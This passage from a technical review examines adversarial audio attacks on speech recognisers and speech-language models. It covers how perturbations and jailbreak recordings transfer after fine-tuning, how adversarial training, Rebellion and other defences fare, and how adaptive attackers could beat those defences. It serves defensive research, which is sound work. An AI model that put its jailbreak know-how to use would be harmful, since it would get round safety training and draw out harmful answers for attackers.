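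The results for Whisper-Medium in Polish show what each step contributes. The attacked figure for the base model comes from audio made with a white-box attack on that model, and all the other attacked figures come from replaying the same audio.

| Whisper-Medium, Polish | Clean word error rate | Attacked word error rate | Retained effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public base model | 15.3% | 118.1% | 1 |
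| Plain fine-tuning | 9.6% | 86.7% | 0.75 |
| Standard adversarial training | 12.9% | 44.0% | 0.30 |
| Training on base-model perturbations | 11.0% | 22.4% | 0.11 |
| The same, with the penalty | 10.8% | 19.5% | 0.08 |
| Full method | 12.0% | 24.2% | 0.12 |

Training on base-model perturbations with the penalty, but without the mixed-gradient step, gives lower error on both attacked and clean audio than the full method. If replayed audio from the public model were the only threat, a developer would have no reason to use the full method. The full method also takes longer to train. On one consumer graphics card, one training pass of Whisper-Medium through 30 hours of Polish speech took 0.42 hours with plain fine-tuning, 2.91 hours with standard adversarial training and 5.20 hours with the full method.

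Retained effect can mislead when a defence harms clean performance. Nafez and colleagues also left the fine-tuned Whisper-Medium unchanged and passed the Polish audio through a purifier, a separate model meant to remove perturbations before transcription. Replayed audio then produced an error rate of 51.8%, for a retained effect of 0.28, slightly better than standard adversarial training. But the purifier also raised the clean error rate from 9.6% to 23.1%, and retained effect leaves out these added errors because it subtracts the clean error rate. An ordinary denoiser did almost no harm to clean speech but left the replayed attack largely intact, with an error rate of 64.2%.

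### When the attacker copies the defence

All the defended figures so far are for an attacker who works only with the public base model. Nafez and colleagues also tested a better-informed attacker, who knew the whole training procedure and trained a surrogate on public audiobook recordings. This attacker never queried the private model while computing the perturbations.

Training on base-model perturbations alone defends poorly against this attack. The Polish Whisper-Medium trained this way had an error rate of 57.6%, compared with 22.4% on replayed audio. Adding the penalty barely changed the error rate (56.6%), but the full method lowered it to 44.1%. So most of the improvement comes from the mixed-gradient step, even though that step slightly weakened the defence against replays.

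The next table orders these attackers by how much they know. Each number in brackets is the damage divided by the 102.8 points that the original attack did to the base model. For replayed audio, this is the retained effect defined earlier. The other rows use new audio, so the number compares a new attack with the original.

| Attacker's source (Whisper-Medium, Polish) | Training on base-model perturbations | Standard adversarial training | Full method |
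|---|---|---|---|
| Public base model only | 22.4% (0.11) | 44.0% (0.30) | 24.2% (0.12) |
| Surrogate with the same defence, trained on audiobooks | 57.6% (0.45) | – | 44.1% (0.31) |
| Surrogate with the same defence and the same training data | – | – | 48.6% (0.36) |
| The private model's own weights | 65.8% (0.53) | 57.0% (0.43) | 57.5% (0.44) |

Most of the full method's lead over standard adversarial training disappears as the attacker learns more. The lead averages fifteen percentage points on replayed audio. Under the surrogate attack, it is about two points (43.1% against 45.0%), averaged over two languages and three models. Under a fresh white-box attack, the two methods are within 0.6 points of each other in all four comparisons. Because of the compute required, Nafez and colleagues did not repeat their training runs, and they report no error bars. A two-point difference could easily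 come from chance variation in training, though the gap of nearly twenty points on Polish Whisper-Medium replays almost certainly does not.

The surrogate in the third row of the table had the same architecture, starting weights, training data and settings as the private model, and differed only in the random choices made during training. Its perturbations still did less damage than a white-box attack, by eight or nine percentage points. Keeping the weights private therefore provides some protection even against an attacker who has reproduced everything else, but not much, since nearly half the words still came out wrong.

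To check that their main attack wasn't weak, the team replayed audio from seven other attacks, several of them designed to transfer well, to the fully defended models. None raised the error rate by as much as four percentage points over the main attack. The largest increase came from running ordinary PGD for longer, which raised the error rate of Portuguese Whisper-Medium from 21.7% to 25.3%. In the surrogate test, combining several saved copies of the surrogate raised the rate for Polish Whisper-Medium from 44.1% to 46.4%. The reported error rates are therefore somewhat too low, but not by enough to change the order of the defences.

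### Common ancestry

Adversarial audio transfers well from a base model to its fine-tuned versions partly because they start from the same weights. It transfers less well between recognisers that share only a general design. *Hearing the Unspoken* (2026) tested untargeted perturbations on pairs of unrelated models. Audio made on one frame-labelling recogniser raised another's error rate from 2% on clean speech to at most 19%, and it had no useful effect on a small Whisper model. That increase of at most 17 points is much smaller than the average of 76 points that Nafez and colleagues found, although they used a different attack, so the figures aren't strictly comparable.

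A company that fine-tunes a model therefore has reason to keep the identity of the base model secret. This offers only weak protection, because there are few popular public recognisers and an attacker could make audio against each one and try them all.

### Jailbreaks carry over less often

In 2024, Peri and colleagues ran the closest test on speech-language models. They computed jailbreak perturbations on one of their own four models and replayed the audio to the others. All four had the same frozen audio encoder. Two used the language model Flan-T5 and differed in whether training began with a round of speech transcription. The other two used Mistral, and one had extra safety tuning on written requests before the team connected it to the audio encoder.

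The table gives the share of initially safe clips on which each model produced a harmful and relevant answer. The last column gives the random-noise control described earlier, which counts any success in three tries.

| Model receiving the audio | Made on Flan-T5, no transcription stage | Made on Flan-T5 with transcription stage | Made on Mistral | Made on Mistral with extra safety tuning | Random noise (30 / 60 dB) |
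|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5, no transcription stage | – | 3.7% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.6% / 0.3% |
| Flan-T5 with transcription stage | 6.0% | – | 2.3% | 1.7% | 1.7% / 2.8% |
| Mistral | 17.8% | 14.2% | – | 19.5% | 3.4% / 2.7% |
| Mistral with extra safety tuning | 11.6% | 6.6% | 11.9% | – | 7.3% / 5.0% |

The cell closest to a before-and-after test is the one where audio made on the plain Mistral model plays to the version with extra safety tuning. It succeeded on 11.9% of clips, or 36 of 302. A single try with random noise would have worked on about 2%, if the three tries were independent. The replayed audio therefore did carry something over, but not much. A fresh attack on the plain Mistral model succeeded on about 97% of its initially safe clips, which would put the retained effect near 0.12, compared with 0.75 for the Polish Whisper-Medium after plain fine-tuning. (This is a rough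 figure, because each Mistral model has its own set of initially safe clips.)

Safety tuning does not explain the low figure. Audio made on a Flan-T5 model, which has a completely different language model, jailbroke the safety-tuned Mistral on 11.6% of clips, practically the same rate as audio made on the plain Mistral. Audio made on the safety-tuned Mistral jailbroke the plain version on 19.5% of clips, against 17.8% for audio from Flan-T5. Sharing a language model with the target therefore gave the attacker almost no advantage. The choice of target mattered more, as both Mistral versions were generally easier to jailbreak than either Flan-T5 version.

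The two Mistral models are also less directly related than the recognisers, which are a base model and its descendant. Peri and colleagues tuned the text model first and trained the speech components afterwards, so the two systems have different adapters as well as different safety training. A perturbation fitted to one adapter reaches the other language model in a different form, even though the encoder is identical. Safety-tuning a finished speech-language model would change less, so the old audio might work better.

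The attacks also differed. The jailbreak perturbations were far quieter than the recogniser ones, with less than a three-thousandth of their energy relative to the speech. Peri and colleagues stopped each attack as soon as the model gave a harmful answer, so the perturbations only just work on the model they were made against. Nafez and colleagues kept increasing the damage up to a limit. A jailbreak also has to produce a particular kind of answer, while an attack on a recogniser succeeds if it causes almost any mistake. Each of these differences would make the jailbreak audio less likely to transfer, so the gap between 0.12 and 0.75 doesn't show that speech-language models are inherently safer against replays.

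More recent models show a similar pattern. *GRM* (Wang, Na and colleagues, 2026) found that universal jailbreak perturbations are largely model-specific, though those made on Qwen2.5-Omni are a partial exception.

### The missing test

The direct test would be to save successful jailbreak recordings, safety-tune the same speech-language model, and play the recordings again. No published study appears to have done this. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) describes earlier safety research on these models as concerned only with attacks at inference time, after training has finished. That description fits the evaluations of fresh attacks reasonably well, and it may explain why replaying old attacks after further training has received so little attention.

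The recogniser results are a reasonable guide to some of what the experiment might find. Fine-tuning trained every recogniser to transcribe its language correctly, but the replayed audio still made it fail. Even a large amount of further training can evidently improve a skill without making the model more resistant to an old attack on it, at least when the training includes no perturbed audio.

Applying this result to jailbreaks requires several untested assumptions. Fine-tuning a recogniser for Polish teaches it to write Polish words, which doesn't work against an attacker who just wants to cause any error. Safety fine-tuning trains the model to refuse the very requests a jailbreaker wants answered, so it could stop more of the old recordings than language tuning did. But safety fine-tuning often leaves the audio encoder unchanged, so the old perturbation may reach the later parts of the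 model almost intact.

Whether an attack is targeted or untargeted also matters. Nafez and colleagues did not test targeted attacks, which make a recogniser write a chosen sentence, on fine-tuned recognisers. *Hearing the Unspoken* cites earlier work that found such attacks unlikely to transfer between real-world recognisers. A jailbreak falls between the two types because many answers would satisfy the attacker, but the model has to comply with the request and confusing it is not enough.

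The experiment would take little extra effort. Anyone who runs a fresh attack before and after safety tuning already has both models and the recordings made against the original, and would only need to play those recordings to the tuned model.

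## Do safety fine-tuning and adversarial training stop a fresh attack?

Safety fine-tuning on its own does little to stop a fresh white-box attack on a speech-language model. Adversarial training helps more, but in the most direct test the attacker still got harmful answers to 29% of requests from the best model and to two thirds of requests from the best version of a smaller model. A method from late 2025 that needs less compute disturbs the model's internal representations during training. It brought the success rate of one attack close to zero, but the rate rose again to about a third when the attacker used a longer piece of audio.

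### Safety fine-tuning on its own

In *SpeechGuard*, Peri and colleagues started with two public language models that had no explicit safety training. Flan-T5 answered 2.2% of typed harmful questions safely, and Mistral answered 3.9%. They then joined each model to an audio encoder and trained it on spoken requests, some of them harmful and paired with refusals. Among the versions also trained on transcription, the Flan-T5 model answered 97.5% of spoken harmful questions safely and the Mistral model answered 81.4%.

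The team chose the test questions from a list of 390, keeping the 180 that two leading language models both declined to answer. Fifteen people read them aloud. Each question appears at two sampling rates, so the 360 recordings contain only 180 different questions.

None of this training stopped the fresh white-box attack described earlier, which succeeded on 93% to 97% of the recordings that each model had initially answered safely. Extra safety tuning on written requests raised Mistral's safety rate on ordinary audio from 81.4% to 84.2%, but didn't make it more resistant to the attack. The attack succeeded on 96.6% of eligible recordings for the plain version and 97.0% for the tuned one. It cut the number of safe and relevant answers from about 292 to about 10 for the plain model, and from about 302 to about 9 for the tuned one.

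The extra tuning had a larger effect when the team left ordinary instructions out of the speech training. The safety-tuned Mistral then answered 91.9% of harmful questions safely, compared with 72.5% for the plain version, but it gave helpful answers to only 54% of harmless questions instead of 81%. The team did not report attacks on these more cautious versions. The Flan-T5 results suggest that caution alone wouldn't have helped much, since those models were about 98% safe before the attack and it still succeeded on 93% to 95% of eligible recordings.

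In some successful attacks, the model began with a safe-sounding reply, then supplied the harmful content. Training a model to open with a refusal therefore doesn't guarantee that it will keep refusing.

### Adversarial training on spoken requests

Several of the *SpeechGuard* researchers later made adversarial training practical by attacking only a small set of harmful recordings during training. In *Defending speech-enabled LLMs against adversarial jailbreak threats*, Alexos, Peri and colleagues (2025) tested the method on two models. Both combined a Conformer audio encoder, a common design in speech recognition, with a version of Flan-T5, which had 800 million parameters in one model and three billion in the other.

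The team made three versions of each model. They trained the base version to transcribe 960 hours of audiobooks and then to answer 150 hours of harmless spoken questions. They then used LoRA to train two copies of the base version, each for 100 more epochs (passes through the data). They trained the safety-tuned version on four hours of harmful questions paired with refusals. For the adversarially trained version, they alternated between attacked harmful questions and ordinary harmless ones.

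Each harmful question $x$ in the training set comes with two written replies, an agreeable opening $y_{\text{aff}}$ and a refusal $y_{\text{ref}}$. In an adversarial epoch, the training program takes a batch of harmful questions and runs PGD against the model's current weights $\theta$. The search looks for a perturbation $\delta$ that lowers

$$\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y_{\text{aff}}\big),$$

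where $f_\theta$ is the model, so that it becomes more likely to agree. The program then keeps the attacked audio fixed and adjusts the weights to lower

$$\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y_{\text{ref}}\big),$$

which makes a refusal of that same audio more likely. It repeats this for every batch, computing new perturbations each time because the weights have changed. In an ordinary epoch, it runs no attack and trains the model to give helpful answers to harmless questions. (The one-line objective printed in the paper leaves out the refusal and, read literally, would reward the model for agreeing. The paper's step-by-step algorithm includes it.)

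In standard adversarial training, the attack maximises the same loss that the developer minimises. Here the attack searches for audio that makes the model begin by agreeing, which may not be the audio that makes a refusal least likely. The search could miss a perturbation that draws out harmful content without an agreeable opening, and the model would not be trained to resist it.

Most of the extra computing time goes into the attacks. For the larger model, each adversarial epoch ran 50 attack steps on each of 6,600 harmful clips, which took 330,000 forward and backward passes through the model. An ordinary epoch on all 160,000 harmless clips takes about half as many. Attacking the harmless clips as well would have added another eight million passes per epoch.

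### How often the attack still worked

Alexos and colleagues tested every version with fresh white-box attacks on 66 harmful clips. The table gives the safety rate at the strongest setting they tried and the average number of steps a successful attack needed.

| Training | Smaller model: safety rate | Smaller model: steps | Larger model: safety rate | Larger model: steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base version | 4.5% | 5 | 12.1% | 8 |
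| Safety fine-tuning | 7.6% | 13 | 48.5% | 17 |
| Adversarial training, 25 hours of harmless speech | 25.8% | 18 | 18.2% | 19 |
| Adversarial training, 50 hours of harmless speech | 33.3% | 19 | 60.6% | 23 |
| Adversarial training, 150 hours of harmless speech | 19.7% | 14 | 71.2% | 19 |

Without an attack, the larger model's safety rate was 97.0% after safety fine-tuning and 100% after adversarial training with the full set of harmless speech. Under the weakest attack, the rates were 81.2% and 93.9%, and under the strongest they were 48.5% and 71.2%. Adversarial training's lead over safety fine-tuning grew from three percentage points without an attack to almost 23 under the strongest one.

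The smaller model did much worse. After safety fine-tuning, it answered 85.3% of the clips safely with no attack and 7.6% under attack, only three points better than the base version under attack. The paper's abstract reports relative improvements of up to 300% from adversarial training. For the smaller model, the best result was a rise from 5 safe answers out of 66 to 22, so the attack still succeeded on two thirds of the requests.

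Plain safety tuning left the larger model with more safe answers under attack, but the attack still removed about as many as before. Of the 66 clips, the base version answered 39 safely without an attack and 8 under attack, a loss of 31. The safety-tuned version went from 64 to 32, a loss of 32, so the retained effect (its loss divided by the base version's) is 1.03. The adversarially trained version lost 19, a retained effect of 0.61.

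But the base version had far fewer safe answers to lose. The attack overturned 79% of its safe answers, compared with 50% after safety tuning and 29% after adversarial training. The percentage of safe answers lost is the fairer measure here, and it suggests that safety tuning did help the larger model.

That is a much better result than in *SpeechGuard*, where the attack turned more than nine in ten safe answers unsafe in models built on the same three-billion-parameter Flan-T5. But the two tests differ too much for a direct comparison, because Alexos and colleagues used half as many attack steps and different clips, and their final round of safety tuning used only harmful requests.

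### What produced the gain?

The safety-tuned and adversarially trained versions differ in their training data as well as in the perturbations. Alexos and colleagues used only harmful requests in the final training of the safety-tuned version, but continued to include harmless ones for the adversarially trained version. Cutting the harmless data from 150 hours to 25 lowered the larger model's safety rate from 71.2% to 18.2%, well below the rate for safety tuning alone.

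This 53-point change is more than twice adversarial training's lead over safety tuning. A fairer control would have alternated the harmless speech with unperturbed harmful questions. Without it, it's hard to say how much of the gain came from the perturbations and how much from the additional ordinary training.

The smaller model, however, did best with 50 hours of harmless speech and worse with 150. Alexos and colleagues suspect overfitting and recommend matching the amount of data to the size of the model. Some of this pattern may be chance, because they report only one result for each condition and tested only 66 clips, so a single clip changes the result by 1.5 percentage points.

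The attack in the main test also closely resembled the one used in training. For the larger model, it had the same step size, number of steps and kind of agreeable target. The team tested up to 100 steps and tried smaller step sizes, but never a larger one. Safety was still falling at the largest step size tested, dropping from 77.3% to 71.2% with the last increase.

They observed that success levelled off by 100 steps for most models, and took this as a sign that the attack had converged. But the search may only have got stuck. The attack had no limit on loudness, and according to the checks by Athalye and colleagues described earlier, an attack without a limit should eventually succeed on every clip. The search failed on the 71.2% of clips that stayed safe, but harmful perturbations may still exist for them.

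For the larger model, successful attacks took an average of 17 steps after safety tuning and only slightly more, between 19 and 23, after adversarial training. The average excludes failed attacks, which adversarial training made more common.

Alexos and colleagues report that the perturbations were barely noticeable, at more than 50 dB below the speech, but they don't give separate figures for each model. The strongest attack took steps a hundred times as large as those in *SpeechGuard*, so it may have been louder than the overall figure suggests. The paper also provides no way to check whether the adversarially trained model took more noise to break, which would be a real benefit for someone whose assistant hears a tampered recording.

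### The judge and the missing tests

A language model judged all the answers. To check it, four people labelled 100 question-and-answer pairs, and the judge caught only 65% of the answers they had marked unsafe. The reported safety rates are therefore probably too high. Comparisons between versions are fair only if the judge misses a similar proportion of unsafe answers from each, which may not be the case because adversarial training could change how harmful answers are worded.

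The test clips were all synthetic speech and averaged about two seconds long. Alexos and colleagues kept these clips out of training, but they had generated each harmful question in 2 to 26 voices. The paper doesn't make clear whether the models were trained on the same questions in other voices. If so, the results would be weaker evidence of how well the training carries over to new requests.

The team also didn't report how often the trained models refuse harmless requests. Instead, they measured whether answers to the harmful clips were relevant. *SpeechGuard* counted a refusal as relevant, and Alexos and colleagues used a similar procedure. Under that rule, a model that refused everything would get the highest score for both safety and relevance.

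In the experiment, this combination of training made a familiar white-box attack fail more often on two small models. The team did not replay audio made against the base versions or test other kinds of jailbreak, such as stories and changes of voice. They also did not test any model as large as current speech-language models. The bigger model gained more, which is encouraging, but two sizes are too few to show a trend.

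### Refusing after a bad start

Another possible weakness of training on fixed refusals is that the model learns to begin with an apology but learns little about what to do if an attack makes it begin with "Sure".

*Adversarial Self-Distillation* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, 2026) found that a text model adversarially trained on template refusals still complied when an attacker supplied the beginning of a compliant answer. The paper instead proposes training with two copies of the same model. The first receives the clean request and can refuse it, with an added instruction if necessary. The second receives the attacked request and starts writing its own answer. Training pushes the second copy to continue that answer as the first would, even from points where it has already begun badly.

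Akhondzadeh and colleagues report that attacks succeed less often than against earlier defences, with little loss of accuracy on multiple-choice tests. Their model can also return to a refusal after starting to comply. They did not work with audio, but Alexos and colleagues also trained on ready-made refusals, and their test did not isolate what happens after an attack has made the model's first few words compliant.

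### Rebellion: training against internal shifts

*Rebellion* (Huang, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) is the audio defence that comes closest to dealing with this problem. It trained Qwen2-Audio to write out its reasoning before answering, using 1,000 harmful questions with safety reasoning and 2,000 ordinary examples, half of them maths problems. The model can check whether a request is harmful as it reasons, so an attacker has a reason to make it skip that step.

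Huang and colleagues tested the model with AdvWave, an attack that appends computed audio to a spoken question. AdvWave needs white-box access. In this study, they computed the audio afresh for each model they tested, aiming to make that model produce an empty block of reasoning followed by "Sure".

Before building the defence, the researchers compared the model's internal representations of harmful questions with and without the added audio. The audio shifted the representations only slightly, but this was enough to change the model's predicted next word to "Sure" on at least 74% of prompts, up from none. They conjectured that a model trained to reason safely despite such shifts would also resist the audio that causes them.

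Their training objective is

$$\min_w\ \max_{\|\epsilon\|\le\rho}\ \alpha f_\epsilon(w;\mathcal{D}_{\text{safety}})+(1-\alpha)f(w;\mathcal{D}_{\text{benign}}).$$

Here $w$ is the model's weights and $f$ is the training loss. The disturbance $\epsilon$ acts on the model's representations, and $\rho$ limits its size. $\mathcal{D}_{\text{safety}}$ and $\mathcal{D}_{\text{benign}}$ are the safety and ordinary training examples, and $\alpha$ balances them. As in adversarial training, the model trains against the worst disturbance the search can find, which here is the one that most damages its safety reasoning.

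Instead of searching over many steps, Huang and colleagues use a single gradient:

$$\epsilon^*=\rho\,\frac{\nabla f(w;\mathcal{D}_{\text{safety}})}{\|\nabla f(w;\mathcal{D}_{\text{safety}})\|}.$$

This adds one backward pass to each training step, whereas Alexos and colleagues used 30 or 50 attack steps per clip. It also avoids computing an adversarial waveform. However, a disturbance inside the model may not match anything an attacker can produce with sound, so only an attack through the audio can show whether the training works.

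The next table gives the percentage of answers that a moderation model classed as harmful. The rephrased questions contain no computed audio.

| Version of Qwen2-Audio | Plain harmful questions | Rephrased questions | AdvWave, 3 seconds | AdvWave, 12 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 12.31% | 68.55% | 90.00% | – |
| Standard reasoning training | 0% | 50.56% | 26.25% | 90.00% |
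| Rebellion | 0% | 0% | 1.25% | 32.50% |

The AdvWave figures are all multiples of 1.25%, which suggests that the test had 80 questions. If so, Rebellion gave one harmful answer under the three-second attack and 26 under the 12-second attack. At nine seconds, its rate of harmful answers was 28.75%. The gain over standard training is still large, but a defender who saw only the three-second result would conclude that the attack had almost disappeared, when the attacker just needed more audio.

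Under the 12-second attack, 65% of Rebellion's answers began with "Sure", but only half as many were harmful. In the example the team gives, the model agrees to write a computer virus, then starts reasoning about its safety rules and refuses, which they call "thinking twice". This is the reverse of the SpeechGuard answers that started safely and became harmful.

Huang and colleagues used full access to Rebellion's weights to compute new audio against it, but they kept aiming for the same opening, even though the defended model often didn't follow that opening with a harmful answer. An adaptive attack would have to aim for an answer that stays harmful after the opening. The 32.5% is therefore a result for a fresh attack, and probably underestimates what an attacker who had read the paper could achieve.

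The model still performed well on ordinary tasks after Rebellion training. It solved 36.3% of school maths problems, the same as with standard reasoning training, and answered 46.1% of biology questions correctly, compared with 43.6% with standard training. Neither test measures whether the model refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous, which is where a more cautious model would be most likely to fail.

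The size of the training disturbance also matters. A disturbance a tenth of the default size protected as well as the default against three seconds of AdvWave, but 13.39% of answers to rephrased questions were still harmful. A disturbance ten times the default size raised AdvWave's success back to 28.75% and lowered biology accuracy to 38.7%. Huang and colleagues think that the disturbed safety loss is too hard to reduce at that size, so the model learns both safety and ordinary reasoning less well.

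One result from standard reasoning training resembles a finding by Alexos and colleagues. AdvWave succeeded on 26.25% of questions when training gave equal weight to safety and ordinary examples, and on 87.5% when it used only safety examples, almost as often as on the untrained model. But using only safety examples cut harmful answers to rephrased questions from 50.56% to 0.56%. Neither study explains why ordinary data helps against computed attacks such as AdvWave, but both suggest that developers shouldn't judge a safety-heavy training mix only by how often the model refuses.

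### Latent-space training in text models

Researchers working on text models have used methods like Rebellion for longer, partly because they can't change words in small, continuous steps. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) describes two of these methods. One perturbs the embeddings, the vectors that represent the prompt's words, which is much faster than searching for adversarial text. The other, latent adversarial training, perturbs activations deeper in the model to bring out harmful behaviour, then trains the model to resist.

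*Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) ranks latent adversarial training among the most effective defences for text, but notes that it can make models less useful and needs many harmful prompts. The paper's own variant trains on just 66 statements from personality research, none of them about harmful requests. With this variant, the paper reports near-zero attack success on direct requests and five kinds of text jailbreak.

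No study from 2026 appears to have applied latent adversarial training in this form to a speech-language model. Rebellion is close because it also perturbs representations during training, but it searches for perturbations that raise the loss on safety reasoning, not ones that produce a particular harmful answer. The results from text are a reason to try the method on audio, but they don't show how well it would resist an attacker who can compute gradients back to the waveform.

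### Other trained defences

Few other defences train the speech-language model itself. The May 2026 survey by Feng and colleagues lists only three that do, including the one by Alexos and colleagues, and describes all three as costly. The survey's comparison on ten models left out training-based defences.

One of the two, *SEA* (2025), addresses the shortage of harmful audio for training by using text together with synthetic embeddings in place of the missing recordings. The other, *Reshaping Representation Space to Balance the Safety and Over-rejection* (2025), fine-tunes Qwen audio models so that they represent harmful and harmless requests differently. The reported average increase in refusals of harmless requests was only 0.88%.

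In the later paper *AEGIS*, Liao, Chiu and colleagues (2026) got less favourable results when they retrained the representation-reshaping method on their own data and tested it on Qwen2-Audio with three sets of jailbreak recordings. Unsafe answers fell from 12.6% to 11.6% on one set and from 42.5% to 38.7% on another, but rose from 16.7% to 26.3% on the third. Refusals of harmless requests rose by 11.3 percentage points. OmniSteer, another training-based defence, changed the unsafe rate by about half a percentage point or less on every set. The researchers were testing competitors to their own defence, and the retraining may not have suited the older methods. Even so, the results are a reason not to assume that a defence that does well on one benchmark will do well on another.

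Liao and colleagues propose a defence that keeps the original model frozen and adds two trained parts. A small network uses the representation in a middle layer to estimate how risky the request is. If the estimate passes a threshold, LoRA adapters in later layers push the model towards refusing. Across six models and the same three sets of recordings, the defence cut the average unsafe rate from 17.9% to 0.4%. When they left the test benchmark out of training, the rate was 2.6%.

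The risk estimate mainly limits refusals of harmless requests. On Qwen2-Audio, leaving the adapters on for every request gave similar safety but raised these refusals by 21.9 points, compared with 5.3 points when the estimate controlled the adapters.

All of these tests used fixed benchmark recordings, so none measures a fresh attack on the defended model. The recordings were also fairly weak. They drew unsafe answers from undefended models only 17.9% of the time, while AdvWave succeeded on 90% of questions to undefended Qwen2-Audio. An attacker with the weights could try to keep the risk estimate below the threshold that switches on the adapters. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test adaptive attacks.

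Zhang, Mi and colleagues (2026), in *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable*, trained a speech tokenizer, which turns the waveform into representations for the language model, much like the audio encoder in the models above. They first trained it on about 96,700 hours of speech with added random noise, using Whisper's representation of the clean speech as a guide. They then fine-tuned it on 2,000 recordings altered by their own attack, again with the clean speech as the target. This resembles the penalty in TransferBreaker, which also pulls the representation of attacked speech towards a clean one.

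The researchers tested the tokenizer by connecting it to a small language model and measuring how well the system understood spoken commands. With noise training alone, the system scored 93.0 on clean audio and 62.4 under attack. After fine-tuning on attacked audio, it scored 92.7 and 77.9. StableToken, an existing tokenizer designed to withstand noise, scored 95.4 with random noise but only 35.0 under attack.

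Zhang and colleagues computed the attack on a group of surrogate encoders, without using the gradients of the tokenizer they were defending. The 77.9 was therefore measured against an attacker who can't see the defended system, and a fresh white-box attack might do more damage. They also used the same attack method to make the recordings for fine-tuning. The task was to understand commands, so the test doesn't show whether a safety-tuned model connected to this tokenizer would keep refusing harmful requests.

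## Why can an attack outlast safety fine-tuning?

Fine-tuning can change what a model answers without much changing how it reacts to a small disturbance in the audio. An attack could survive it for at least three reasons. The tuned model may be sensitive to the same disturbances as its base model, its audio encoder may not have changed at all, or its refusals may depend on the first few words of the reply, which an attack can control. More than one of these may apply to the same model. None is directly supported by tests that play old jailbreak recordings to a safety-tuned speech-language model, so applying them to that case is inference.

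### A shared direction of attack

Write $\mathcal{L}_b$ and $\mathcal{L}_t$ for the losses of the base and tuned models on the correct output. For a small perturbation $\delta$, the loss changes almost in a straight line:

$$\mathcal{L}_b(x+\delta)\approx\mathcal{L}_b(x)+g_b\cdot\delta .$$

Here $g_b$ is the base model's gradient, with one number for each sample of the waveform. An attacker who may change each sample by at most $\epsilon$ does the most damage by moving every sample the full distance, up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative. The perturbation is then $\epsilon u_b$, where $u_b$ is the list of signs of $g_b$. When the attacker plays the same audio to the tuned model, its loss rises by

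$$\mathcal{L}_t(x+\epsilon u_b)-\mathcal{L}_t(x)\approx\epsilon\, g_t\cdot u_b .$$

Nafez and colleagues use this result to explain why adversarial audio made on a public speech recogniser also damages the performance of private versions. The damage depends on the size of the perturbation and on how well the tuned model's gradient $g_t$ aligns with the old direction. A fresh attack would use the signs of $g_t$ instead and raise the loss by $\epsilon\|g_t\|_1$, where $\|g_t\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries.

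Suppose an audio clip has just two samples, $\epsilon$ is 0.1, and the base model's gradient is $(4, 3)$. The attack adds 0.1 to both samples and raises the base model's loss by $0.1\times(4+3)=0.7$. The table shows three possible outcomes of fine-tuning.

| Tuned model (invented) | Gradient | Rise in loss, old audio | Rise in loss, fresh attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient keeps its direction | (3, 2) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
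| Gradient turns | (3, −2) | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Gradient shrinks | (0.3, 0.2) | 0.05 | 0.05 |

If the gradient keeps its direction, the old audio retains 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71, of its effect. If the gradient changes direction or shrinks, the old audio nearly stops working, but only the model with the smaller gradient is hard to attack with new audio. Replaying the old audio would give almost the same result on those two models.

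Nafez and colleagues trained recognisers on base-model perturbations, which stopped most replayed adversarial audio from working but left the recognisers vulnerable to new white-box attacks. This also fits the formula. The training reduces $g_t\cdot u_b$, the sensitivity in one direction, but there is no particular reason to expect it to reduce the rest of the gradient.

### Why training on natural speech may not help

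Safety fine-tuning uses ordinary recordings, so it does not directly limit how much a small change to the waveform can lower the likelihood of a refusal.

It helps to measure this with a refusal margin, the natural logarithm of the odds that the model opens with a refusal rather than with agreement. Suppose a three-second recording has 48,000 samples, and changing any one of them by a small amount changes the margin by a tenth of that amount. An attack that moves every sample by 0.001 in the harmful direction lowers the margin by

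$$48{,}000\times0.1\times0.001=4.8,$$

which cuts the odds of a refusal by a factor of more than 100. If the same changes had random signs, most of their effects would cancel, and the margin would typically move by only about 0.02.

Real models are not this uniform, but the cancellation explains why random noise is so much weaker than a computed perturbation. It also suggests why adding more voices to the training data may not help much. The waveforms of two people asking the same question differ by far more than a perturbation changes a recording, but nothing makes that difference point in the direction an attacker would choose. A model could therefore refuse every natural recording in a large test set and still comply when a small computed perturbation is added to any of them.

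### How good is the gradient explanation?

Demontis, Melis and colleagues gave the general account in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) and tested it on classifiers for handwritten digits, faces and Android malware. Attacks transferred better when the surrogate's gradients aligned with the target's and when the target's gradients were larger. A surrogate with a smoother loss also helped, because an attack built on a less smooth loss can depend on quirks that the target doesn't share.

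The evidence for speech is less direct. The recognisers' error rates are consistent with the formula, but other mechanisms could also produce them. Nafez and colleagues also define "fundamental" perturbations as those whose effect on the base model persists after fine-tuning. The term is useful but doesn't explain why the effect persists.

The straight-line approximation is also weak because PGD takes many steps. *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Intermediate-level Perturbation Decay* (2023) found that the gradients of the surrogate and the target can drift further apart as the steps continue. Nafez and colleagues reply that their perturbations are small, and cite earlier evidence that first-order effects explain much of the vulnerability of neural networks. That may be enough to explain which direction does harm, but it is unlikely to predict how much harm follows once Whisper starts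 producing repeated or made-up text.

Researchers could test the explanation by calculating $g_t\cdot u_b$ for each saved recording and checking whether it predicts which recordings still work. For jailbreaks, they should use the gradient of the refusal margin instead of the gradient of the loss on a refusal, because the loss becomes almost flat when the model is nearly certain to refuse, even if the margin is as steep as before.

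### An encoder that training left alone

If safety fine-tuning changes only the language model, the encoder and adapter turn an old adversarial recording into the same vectors as before. If fine-tuning also changes the adapter, the encoder's output is still the same, including any corruption the perturbation caused.

That corruption can be enough to control the answer. In *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder*, Ziv, Lapid and Sipper (2025) computed new universal perturbations without using Qwen2-Audio's language model. These perturbations made the full system output the researchers' chosen phrases on 73% to 93% of recordings on average, depending on the phrase.

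A frozen encoder could also help keep the gradients aligned. The gradient at the waveform is a product of two parts,

$$g=J^{\top}v,$$

where $J$ describes how the encoder's output responds to each sample, and $v$ describes how the loss responds to the encoder's output. Tuning the later parts of the model changes $v$ but leaves $J$ alone.

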